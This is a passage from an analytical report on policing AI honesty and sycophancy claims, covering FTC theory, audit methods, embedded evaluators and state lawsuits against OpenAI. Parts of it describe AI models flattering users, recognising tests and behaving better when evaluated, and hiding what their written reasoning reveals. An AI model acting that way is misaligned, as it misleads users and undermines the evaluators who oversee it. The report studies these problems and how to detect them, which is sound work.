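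Vagueness makes this worse, since the FTC concedes in a footnote that the line for what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw". The joint comment warns that companies may change their products just to avoid an expensive investigation, and that the FTC could use that fear selectively. It points out that the FTC has taken no action against xAI over several episodes in which Grok's behavior changed in ways users would not expect, including a period when it praised Elon Musk effusively. Moriarty finds a similar inconsistency. Ferguson once dissented when the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department, saying that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, but three states have since sued Snap for claiming that the chatbot was safe for children.

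The critics accept that the FTC can police advertising. Commercial speech gets less constitutional protection than other speech, and the government may act against false or misleading advertisements. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF call the Workado, DoNotPay and IntelliVision cases a correct use of the FTC's power because each concerned what a company told customers its product could do. The remedy is also milder, because a company that cannot support a claim such as "half as sycophantic" can delete it without changing the product's answers.

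Checking an advertisement can still require judging answers. To test a claim like "tells you the truth" on a disputed question, the FTC would have to decide which answers are true, which is what its critics fear. Sayyed would confine the FTC to matters it can verify objectively, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named.

Sycophancy is easier for the FTC to handle than truthfulness because the agency doesn't have to decide which side of a dispute should win. It can present the same dispute from each side, as the ELEPHANT test does, and show that the answers favor whichever side the user takes. A company's promise not to flatter is therefore one of the safer honesty claims for a government agency to investigate.

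The joint comment also suggests disclosures that courts might accept, such as publishing system prompts. Because the prompts already exist, a company would not have to characterize its own values. However, a prompt does not reveal everything that shapes the answers, as Grok 4's searches for Musk's views showed. The groups consider current benchmarks too flawed to be mandatory but think they could support companies' voluntary claims.

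### Whether the theory would cover sycophancy

The examples that commenters quote from the FTC's proposal concern politics, not flattery. The theory would extend to sycophancy only if users expect accuracy, the company trained its assistant to win their approval, it did not tell them about this training, and the training mattered to them.

The first premise is plausible for factual questions. It is less plausible for personal advice, where a reasonable assistant could give many answers and some users mainly want comfort. A user who mistakes flattery for good advice has not asked to be flattered, so a company could not show that flattery serves the user's objective merely by citing the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred it. A survey would help, because a regulator could ask users whether they expect an assistant to change its advice to suit them.

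The second premise is the hardest to establish. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the proposal as aimed at companies that intentionally steer answers, but sycophancy is often an unintended effect of a deliberate choice.

Suppose training scores each answer by a weighted average of correctness and user approval, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A frank answer gets 1.0 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 1.0. If correctness counts for 70 percent and approval for 30 percent, the frank answer scores higher, 0.85 to 0.72. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75. The formula doesn't reward flattery as such, but somebody at the company chose the weights that determine which answer scores higher.

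OpenAI's GPT-4o update is a fairly weak case for the FTC's theory because the company rewarded thumbs-up ratings without testing for flattery and soon withdrew the update. That looks more like a technical failure than a hidden aim. The FTC could have a stronger case against a company that saw flattery rising in its own tests and kept the reward because users came back more often. That company would have knowingly sacrificed accuracy for repeat business, and the FTC treats a commercial motive like any other. The case would be even easier to prove if a system prompt told the assistant to take the user's side.

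Investigators would therefore need the company's internal test results and records of its release decisions. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant can be very sycophantic even if its maker never rewarded it for winning approval, so the model's answers alone could not establish the company's aim.

Intent is usually irrelevant in a deception case. It matters here because the supposed promise is about what the system aims to do, so it is false only if the system's aims are different. The invented advertisement is about a result. If "half as sycophantic" is untrue, the FTC can apply its ordinary rules without the new theory, whether the flattery was a goal or an accident.

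On the third premise, companies would point to their warnings. ICLE lists six providers that tell users to expect mistakes, including Anthropic, whose terms advise people to confirm answers independently. It considers these specific warnings stronger than any broad promise of accuracy in the marketing. But a general warning about errors does not reveal that the errors tend to favor the user's own opinion. Users who knew that would have reason to be most suspicious of the answers they most wanted to hear. Under the FTC's proposed standard, a notice in the terms of service would be inadequate anyway. An adequate one might appear in the chat window and read: "We train this assistant partly on users' ratings, and it tends to agree with you."

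The last premise, that the omission mattered, also needs evidence. The FTC proposes to presume that it did, but Sayyed cites the agency's commitment to take special care when a claim is only implied. That people prefer flattery they haven't noticed does not show what they would choose if they knew about it. Researchers could test this by telling half of a group of shoppers how often each assistant sides with its users, then comparing the two halves' choices. Companies' marketing is also some evidence, since Google probably would not have advertised "reduced sycophancy" if it thought buyers didn't care.

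### Federal purchasing

The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, because it can generally choose which products it buys. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", issued in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles.

The order's first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's idea of neutrality is itself politically contested, because it treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology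 to exclude and lists ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias among its concerns.

In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to put these principles into contracts. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable-use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for details of training, system prompts and the results of bias tests. Under the executive order, vendors can meet the transparency requirement for ideological judgments by disclosing such material, and agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights where practicable.

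Agencies check compliance largely through these documents and users' reports, and the guidance sets no common test or pass mark. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the system.

The truth-seeking requirement would in principle cover a model that endorsed an official's mistaken belief, but the official would be unlikely to report it, and a test that compares left-wing and right-wing prompts could miss it. A federal contract is therefore poor evidence for an advertising claim that a product "tells you the truth", though the vendor's test results might be useful if it published them.

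Politics may also affect who gets the contracts. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF contrast two decisions. The Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract shortly after Grok praised Hitler, while in February 2026 the administration ordered agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, which President Trump had called a "woke" company. Neither decision is strong evidence of how agencies apply the two principles, since xAI won its contract just before the purchasing order and Anthropic was in a dispute with the government over the terms of military use. But a vendor that fears losing federal business for political reasons has a motive to adjust its model's answers to suit the administration. If it did so, it would have to tell its other customers under the FTC's theory.

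## Audits, and keeping a tested claim true after updates

Federal agencies judge an AI vendor mostly by documents the vendor wrote. In an audit, an outsider tests the product or examines the vendor's evidence and reports the result. An auditor of an AI product also has to date the result, because next month's version may behave differently.

### An audit of "half as sycophantic"

The auditor first rewrites the advertisement as a claim that a test could disprove. "Half as sycophantic as its leading rival" might become "When a user with a bad plan asks for support, the free version of our assistant endorses the plan at most half as often as the free version of the rival." The auditor then writes down the pass rule before seeing any data. A sensible rule might require the best estimate to be at most 50 percent of the rival's rate and the top of the 95 percent interval to be below 60 percent.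 The invented company's result from 10,000 items per assistant would pass, because the interval ran from 46 to 55 percent. Its result from 1,000 items had the same best estimate but would fail because the interval was too wide.

The auditor then defines the product by its model version, subscription plan, country, language, and memory and personality settings. A brand name is too vague because one app may offer several models and switch between them automatically.

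New test items should stay hidden from both companies. Before testing starts, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing even one word in the file gives a different string, so the auditor can later prove that nobody swapped items to improve the result. Nobody can work backward from the string to the questions.

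The auditor should run the test through ordinary accounts, without telling either company when. Mixing the test items with everyday requests makes them harder to spot, and testing both assistants on the same days keeps an outage from affecting only one. If a provider's terms require permission for automated testing, the auditor can ask for permission covering several months and keep the test dates private.

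A model judge can score the answers, and human raters can estimate its mistakes. If the judge catches a share s of the flattering answers and wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones, the corrected rate is

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.80 and f = 0.02, a measured rate of 7 percent becomes 6.4 percent, and the rival's 14 percent becomes 15.4 percent. The ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.42 because false alarms had added the same amount to both rates, making the products look more alike. The auditor has to estimate s and f separately for each product, and the uncertainty in those estimates widens the final interval.

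The report should give the interval, the test dates and an expiry date. Six months is a reasonable maximum for products that change this often, but a major update to either assistant should end the claim sooner. If the rival cuts its rate from 14 to 10 percent while the advertiser stays at 7, the advertiser's assistant goes from half as sycophantic as the rival to 70 percent as sycophantic, and the advertisement becomes false even though the advertiser has changed nothing.

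### What each level of access can establish

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the assistant treated ordinary customers on the test dates | Why it behaved that way, and whether the company had seen worse results |
| Developer interface | How a named version behaves over thousands of repeatable runs | What the consumer app's instructions, memory and choice of model add |
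| Internal records | What the company rewarded in training, which test results it left out, and when it changed the product | Whether the product now on sale matches the records |

An auditor can do most of an honesty audit with a few subscriptions and a good set of questions, because the claim is about how the released version behaves toward customers. Evaluators who worry about catastrophic risks want the deepest access they can get. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses dangers that arise earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally.

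Testing the bare model through the developer interface is cheaper but can give the wrong result. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that evaluators of AI agents may miss the effect of the surrounding software if they test only the model. She also said that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, which makers of closed models do not release.

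Auditors with access to internal records can check whether a company's public conclusions are more reassuring than its evidence supports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, compared the public section with a private version and other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A similar review of a sycophancy claim could find unfavorable test results that the company never published.

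### The tested version and the one on sale

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The score put the Maverick model second, but it came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that developers could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

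Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before the launch. Picking the highest-scoring of 27 variants raises the expected score even if all are equally good, because scores vary by chance.

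The case is especially relevant to flattery because the leaderboard measures what voters like. A version tuned to please voters may be more sycophantic than the one on sale, and its score is weak evidence for or against its honesty. An auditor avoids the problem by buying the product as a customer would, instead of accepting a copy from the company.

### Leaked test items

Developers train models on so much text that published test questions can easily end up in it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues checked for this by writing about 1,200 new problems to match a popular set of school mathematics questions. Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, although the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were better at reproducing the old questions tended to show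 larger drops, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

An auditor can use the same method on sycophancy. If an assistant flatters users on 7 percent of published items and 12 percent of new ones of similar difficulty, the company should not advertise the 7 percent figure. The company may have cheated, but it may also have trained on the published items by accident or trained too narrowly on that style of question. Access to the training data could help the auditor identify the cause, but the 7 percent figure is unreliable whatever the cause.

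Once an auditor has sent hidden test questions to a company's servers, the company could in principle store and study them. A careful auditor therefore retires some of the questions after each round.

### Products that recognize a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved well only when tested. Their software monitored the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and turned the pollution controls fully on when these matched the pattern of a laboratory emissions test. On the road, the software let the cars emit up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

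Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable equipment on board. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35. Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults, then admitted the software's purpose to regulators in September 2015. The FTC sued over the company's "clean diesel" advertising in 2016, and Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle with American authorities and car owners.

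A chatbot can recognize a test without being programmed to. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a test of political sycophancy in which the model replied "I think you're testing me" and guessed that the tester wanted to see whether it would simply agree. Similar remarks appeared in about 13 percent of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognizing tests, misbehavior increased in some tests, so the ordinary results were probably somewhat too favorable.

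Volkswagen's engineers intended to deceive regulators, whereas a model may learn during training to behave better when it is being tested. That difference matters for blame, but in both cases buyers receive a worse product than the one tested.

An auditor can test under ordinary conditions, as the West Virginia researchers did. One way is to give the assistant the same dilemma twice, once as a tidy benchmark item and once as a rambling message with typos and irrelevant detail. If it flatters the user in 5 percent of the tidy versions and 12 percent of the messy ones, the second figure is the better guide to what customers get. The comparison can't prove that the assistant behaved better on the tidy versions because it recognized a test, since messy messages may be harder to answer well. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it, because some models can control what their written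 reasoning reveals.

### Detecting a silent change

A product can also change without its maker intending it. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure faults that had degraded Claude's answers over the preceding weeks. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different use. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had not captured the decline users were reporting. A certificate issued in July would therefore have been out of date by late August, and nobody at the company would have known to withdraw it.

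Statisticians treat this as a two-sample problem: do today's answers come from the same distribution as the answers on the audit date? In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. For a given prompt, let x and x′ be two answers from the audit date, y and y′ two answers from today, and k a score for how similar two pieces of text are. Then

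D² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average over many pairs. If nothing has changed, answers from different dates resemble each other as much as answers from the same date, and D² is close to zero. To judge whether a gap could be chance, the tester shuffles the dates among the answers thousands of times and recalculates D². If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, the product has probably changed.

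Gao and colleagues used such a test on commercial services that hosted four of Meta's openly available models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the 31 services gave answers that differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77 percent of the time.

The method works less well on a consumer app, whose answers change with the news, the user's location and stored memories. It also cannot tell a harmless change in style from a rise in flattery. An auditor therefore has to repeat some of the sycophancy items as well. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 7 to 10 percent, the auditor needs about

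(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.03² ≈ 1,350

independent answers on each date. Detecting a rise to 8 percent would take more than 10,000.

An auditor who tests an unchanged product every week at the 5 percent significance level has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Testing at about the 0.1 percent level lowers that chance to roughly 5 percent but makes real changes harder to detect. A practical compromise is to run a small check every week, and a larger test whenever that check raises an alarm and before every planned update.

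### METR at Anthropic

Outside evaluators gained much deeper access to AI companies during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including those models' raw reasoning. Anthropic went further on October 15, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR staff now have company laptops, desks and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams.

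METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, as Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. But Anthropic decides what falls within the categories, according to EconoTimes.

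METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Its right to redact for that assessment covered any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it announced in October. The assessment may have run on earlier terms, since work began in August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

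Redaction should be a smaller problem for an audit of an honesty claim, because the main evidence would be conversations with a product anyone can buy.

### Who pays the evaluator

Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but did accept free use of the models. By contrast, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to test new models and safeguards, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product.

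That fits poorly with Anthropic's stated view that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the work, but it has several reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. It has promised a proposal on government support for embedded evaluators by December 15.

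Good experimental evidence supports paying auditors from a central fund. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of how auditors were paid. AI evaluators may also care more about their reputations than the Gujarat auditors did.

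### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, but none of the four organizations is auditing advertisements.

| Auditor | Subject | Honesty or sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Only where they bear on safety |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Deception of developers, not flattery of users |
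| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Neither is a stated aim |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Possibly, as one kind of misbehavior |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well internal tests capture deception, manipulation and exploitation of scoring flaws | Deception, but sycophancy is not named |

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI comes closest to an honesty audit because it examines OpenAI's own tests for deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can read raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information,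 and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

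These terms improve on some of OpenAI's earlier ones. Contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors and said that payment never depended on the results, but it could still block unfavorable findings by withholding approval.

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but a researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The messages could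 matter a great deal for an honesty claim, since they might show that staff had noticed flattery before the marketing department denied it.

### Illinois's mandatory audits

All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company can end them. An Illinois law, SB 315, will instead require large developers of frontier models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The governor signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

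The law resembles California's and New York's statutes on safety frameworks and serious incidents, and its auditors will probably concentrate on those subjects. A company could therefore pass the audit even if its assistant regularly flattered users. It could truthfully say that it met the audit requirement, but putting "independently audited" beside "tells you the truth" would suggest that someone had audited the assistant's truthfulness.

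### ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's guidance

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organization, could be misunderstood in a similar way. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. Outside certification bodies check that the company does these things, usually with a full audit every three years and lighter annual audits in between. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

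The certificate covers a management process and sets no maximum rate of flattery or falsehood. If a company lists sycophancy among its risks, the certifier can check that someone measures it and acts on the results. The company could pass that check and still sell a sycophantic assistant while it works on the problem. The certificate is therefore decent evidence that the company has a process for managing AI risks, but almost no evidence that its assistant is honest.

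NIST, the government laboratory that tested IntelliVision's face recognition, offers guidance on measurement. In January 2026 it published a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers defining the objective, choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. A companion report from February, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its expected accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Advertisers routinely fail to make this distinction. The uncertainty interval for the wider population is usually broader, because another set of questions might have been harder.

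This guidance gives auditors a respectable method and regulators something to cite when asking whether a test followed accepted practice. It doesn't include an agreed test for sycophancy or a pass mark.

### Small firms and misleading seals

The main expense is people's time, since model runs are cheap. If three raters each spend four minutes on 1,000 of the judge's verdicts, they need 200 hours, or $8,000 at $40 an hour. Designing good questions and analyzing the results could easily cost several times as much. The total is a small expense for a large developer, but a five-person company that sells a tutoring assistant might have to pay it again after every major update. Such a company could not afford a deeper audit like METR's assessment at Anthropic, which occupied about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks.

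The small company can't rely on its supplier's audit alone, because its own instructions and its students' questions may change how the model behaves. But it can make a narrower claim, such as "In our March test, it corrected 9 out of 10 wrong algebra answers," which it can support by testing one product in one subject against an answer key. Requiring a full audit for any mention of honesty would mostly protect large companies from small competitors, and the cost of evidence is already a factor under the reasonable-basis rule.

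Lax certification can mislead the public. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked them every year. The FTC alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and the company agreed to pay $200,000. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* had already found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal, and the standards were too weak to keep them out.

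An "honest AI" seal could attract the same kind of customer. A seal with no version number or expiry date would be worst, because buyers would keep trusting it long after the assistant that earned it had been replaced.

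## State lawsuits, rivals and investors as enforcers in the United States

Most audits of AI companies are voluntary, and the companies set many of the terms, but state attorneys general can compel a company to hand over its internal test results. Rivals can challenge a misleading advertisement in court or before the advertising industry's own review body, and investors can sue over what a company told them when it sold shares. By early December 2026, at least eleven states had sued OpenAI, mostly over claims that ChatGPT was safe.

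### The attorneys general's letter

On December 9, 2025, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They cited reports linking chatbots to several deaths, hospitalizations for psychosis and sexual conversations with children.

The attorneys general call a model sycophantic when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval", which it may do by flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger or urging them to act on impulse. Much of this wording matches OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, which the attorneys general cited. The definition would be hard to apply in court, because a tester can count flattering answers but cannot observe whether a model is single-mindedly pursuing approval. Their definition of "delusional" is even looser.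 It covers outputs that make the system seem human and any output that is false or likely to mislead, including a wrong train time.

The attorneys general said they were concerned that the companies were violating four legal duties by allowing widespread sycophantic output: to warn users of risks, not to market defective products, not to engage in unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, and to protect children's privacy online. On this theory, a company can be liable for sycophantic output even if it never advertised its product as candid, because the product may be defective or the company may have failed to warn of a known risk.

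The letter ended with 16 requests, and the companies had until January 16, 2026, to commit to them. Several would produce the kind of evidence that an honesty claim needs:

- test models for harmful sycophancy before releasing them;
- submit to independent audits that state and federal regulators can review;
- let outsiders evaluate models before release and publish without the company's approval;
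- release safety test results, including those on sycophancy, before each rollout;
- log incidents publicly and publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy;
- tell users if they were exposed to potentially harmful flattery.

The attorneys general did not specify a test or an acceptable score, and a letter cannot create new legal duties. But a company that publicly agreed to release its sycophancy results before every launch would be making a factual statement about its own conduct. If it then launched a model without releasing them, a state could bring a fairly simple deception case.

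### The subpoena

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, 2026, on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). The subjects include advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, minors and seniors, and "model sycophancy", according to a Wall Street Journal list quoted in Political Wire's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026).

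OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and that it already had measures in place to protect users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). A subpoena is a demand for documents, not an accusation. The states were still investigating in October.

For an honesty claim, the subpoena may matter more than the lawsuits because it could give the states internal records that outside testers cannot see. The states asked about engagement and sycophancy together, so they may be looking for evidence that OpenAI tolerated flattery because it kept people using the product.

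### Florida's complaint

Kentucky brought the first state action over an AI chatbot, against Character Technologies, maker of the companion app Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026. Its complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and also names Sam Altman as a defendant. Florida still has to prove its allegations.

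Count III accuses the defendants of deceiving consumers. Florida's legal test for deception is close to the FTC's. The state lists four false representations:

- ChatGPT is safe to use, and safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission;
- ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks, although OpenAI knew that it often gave inaccurate or dangerous information;
- ChatGPT has human characteristics, which it conveys by calling itself "I" and using emotional language;
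- ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing.

Florida adds that OpenAI failed to warn people of the dangers, including those to children. None of these items is a promise that ChatGPT won't flatter its users.

The allegation about complex tasks comes closest to an honesty claim, because it concerns accuracy. Florida cites advertisements that showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state says the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI could call the Ph.D. line puffery, but that defense would be harder to make for an advertisement that shows the product doing a particular job.

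Florida's allegation about human characteristics is more unusual because it treats what the product says as a representation by the company. The same approach could apply to a chatbot's assurances that it is being honest. The complaint describes Allan Brooks, who spent weeks developing a worthless mathematical theory with ChatGPT's encouragement. When he asked whether ChatGPT was role-playing, it replied, "No, I'm not role-playing—and you're not hallucinating this." Florida did not list that reply among the false representations in Count III, although it is a more direct assurance of truthfulness than anything in the advertisements the state cites.

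The state instead presents sycophancy as a harmful "design feature" and alleges that OpenAI used it to prolong conversations, which brought in training data and paid subscriptions. None of the ten counts names sycophancy, although each incorporates the factual section where it appears. The closest language in the counts concerns features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use".

Some of Florida's evidence on sycophancy is weak. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio means little without data on how often "yes" was right. If 10 in every 11 such questions deserved a "yes", a perfectly candid assistant would produce the same ratio. Steven Adler's review of Brooks's chat logs is stronger evidence because Brooks's theory was wrong. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher,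 found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of their communications and flattered him in 91 percent. But Brooks's case became public because it was extreme, so it is poor evidence about the typical user.

Florida also alleges that the flattery was deliberate. But its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had signed the December letter explaining that training on users' ratings can make models sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". OpenAI will presumably quote this. The inconsistency would not defeat the whole case, because a design-defect claim does not depend on intent, and Florida can seek civil penalties if a company merely should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

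Florida also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous" and connects it to the model used by Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. But the admission concerned an update that OpenAI began releasing on April 24, 2025, and by Florida's own account Raine died before then, on the day of an Altman interview that was online by April 15. Earlier versions of GPT-4o may well have been sycophantic, but the state would need separate evidence of that.

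Because Florida pleads sycophancy as part of ChatGPT's design, it does not have to find an advertisement that promised candor or argue about whether the promise was puffery. But it must address difficult questions about what caused each death and whether ChatGPT's answers are protected speech. Florida could have brought a narrower count based on OpenAI's promise, published after the April 2025 update, to test for sycophancy before releases. The subpoenaed records should show whether the company ran those tests, and a court could decide that without judging any of ChatGPT's answers.

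### The suits of October and November

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states shared outside counsel and that their complaints had long identical passages. All eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They also accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", the closest any complaint comes to a claim about honesty.

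As in Florida's case, the states use sycophancy as evidence of manipulation. Bernard and Hendrix report that they cite it, along with the models' imitation of human emotion, to argue that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent. Montana also brings claims under its privacy law, and Iowa's suit has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

Other states could copy New Mexico's recent success against Meta. New Mexico argued that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they were not. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties under the state's consumer law, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) in the newsletter Platformer. The same legal theory would apply easily to honesty claims, since a state would compare what a company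 told the public with what its own records showed.

Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws in October, over harmful advice and alleged addictiveness to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued on November 16. Its attorney general accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, and called the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Like Florida's case, California's combines deception with public nuisance, a doctrine that covers harm to the community as a whole.

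OpenAI responded to the eight states by citing its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and said no system can be perfect. It wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when the company introduced a teen version of ChatGPT with stronger protections. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media has said that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

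As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of any state's case against OpenAI. The most useful early ruling comes from a private suit against Character Technologies in federal court in Florida. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of that case to proceed and said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Her ruling does not bind state courts, and another judge could easily disagree.

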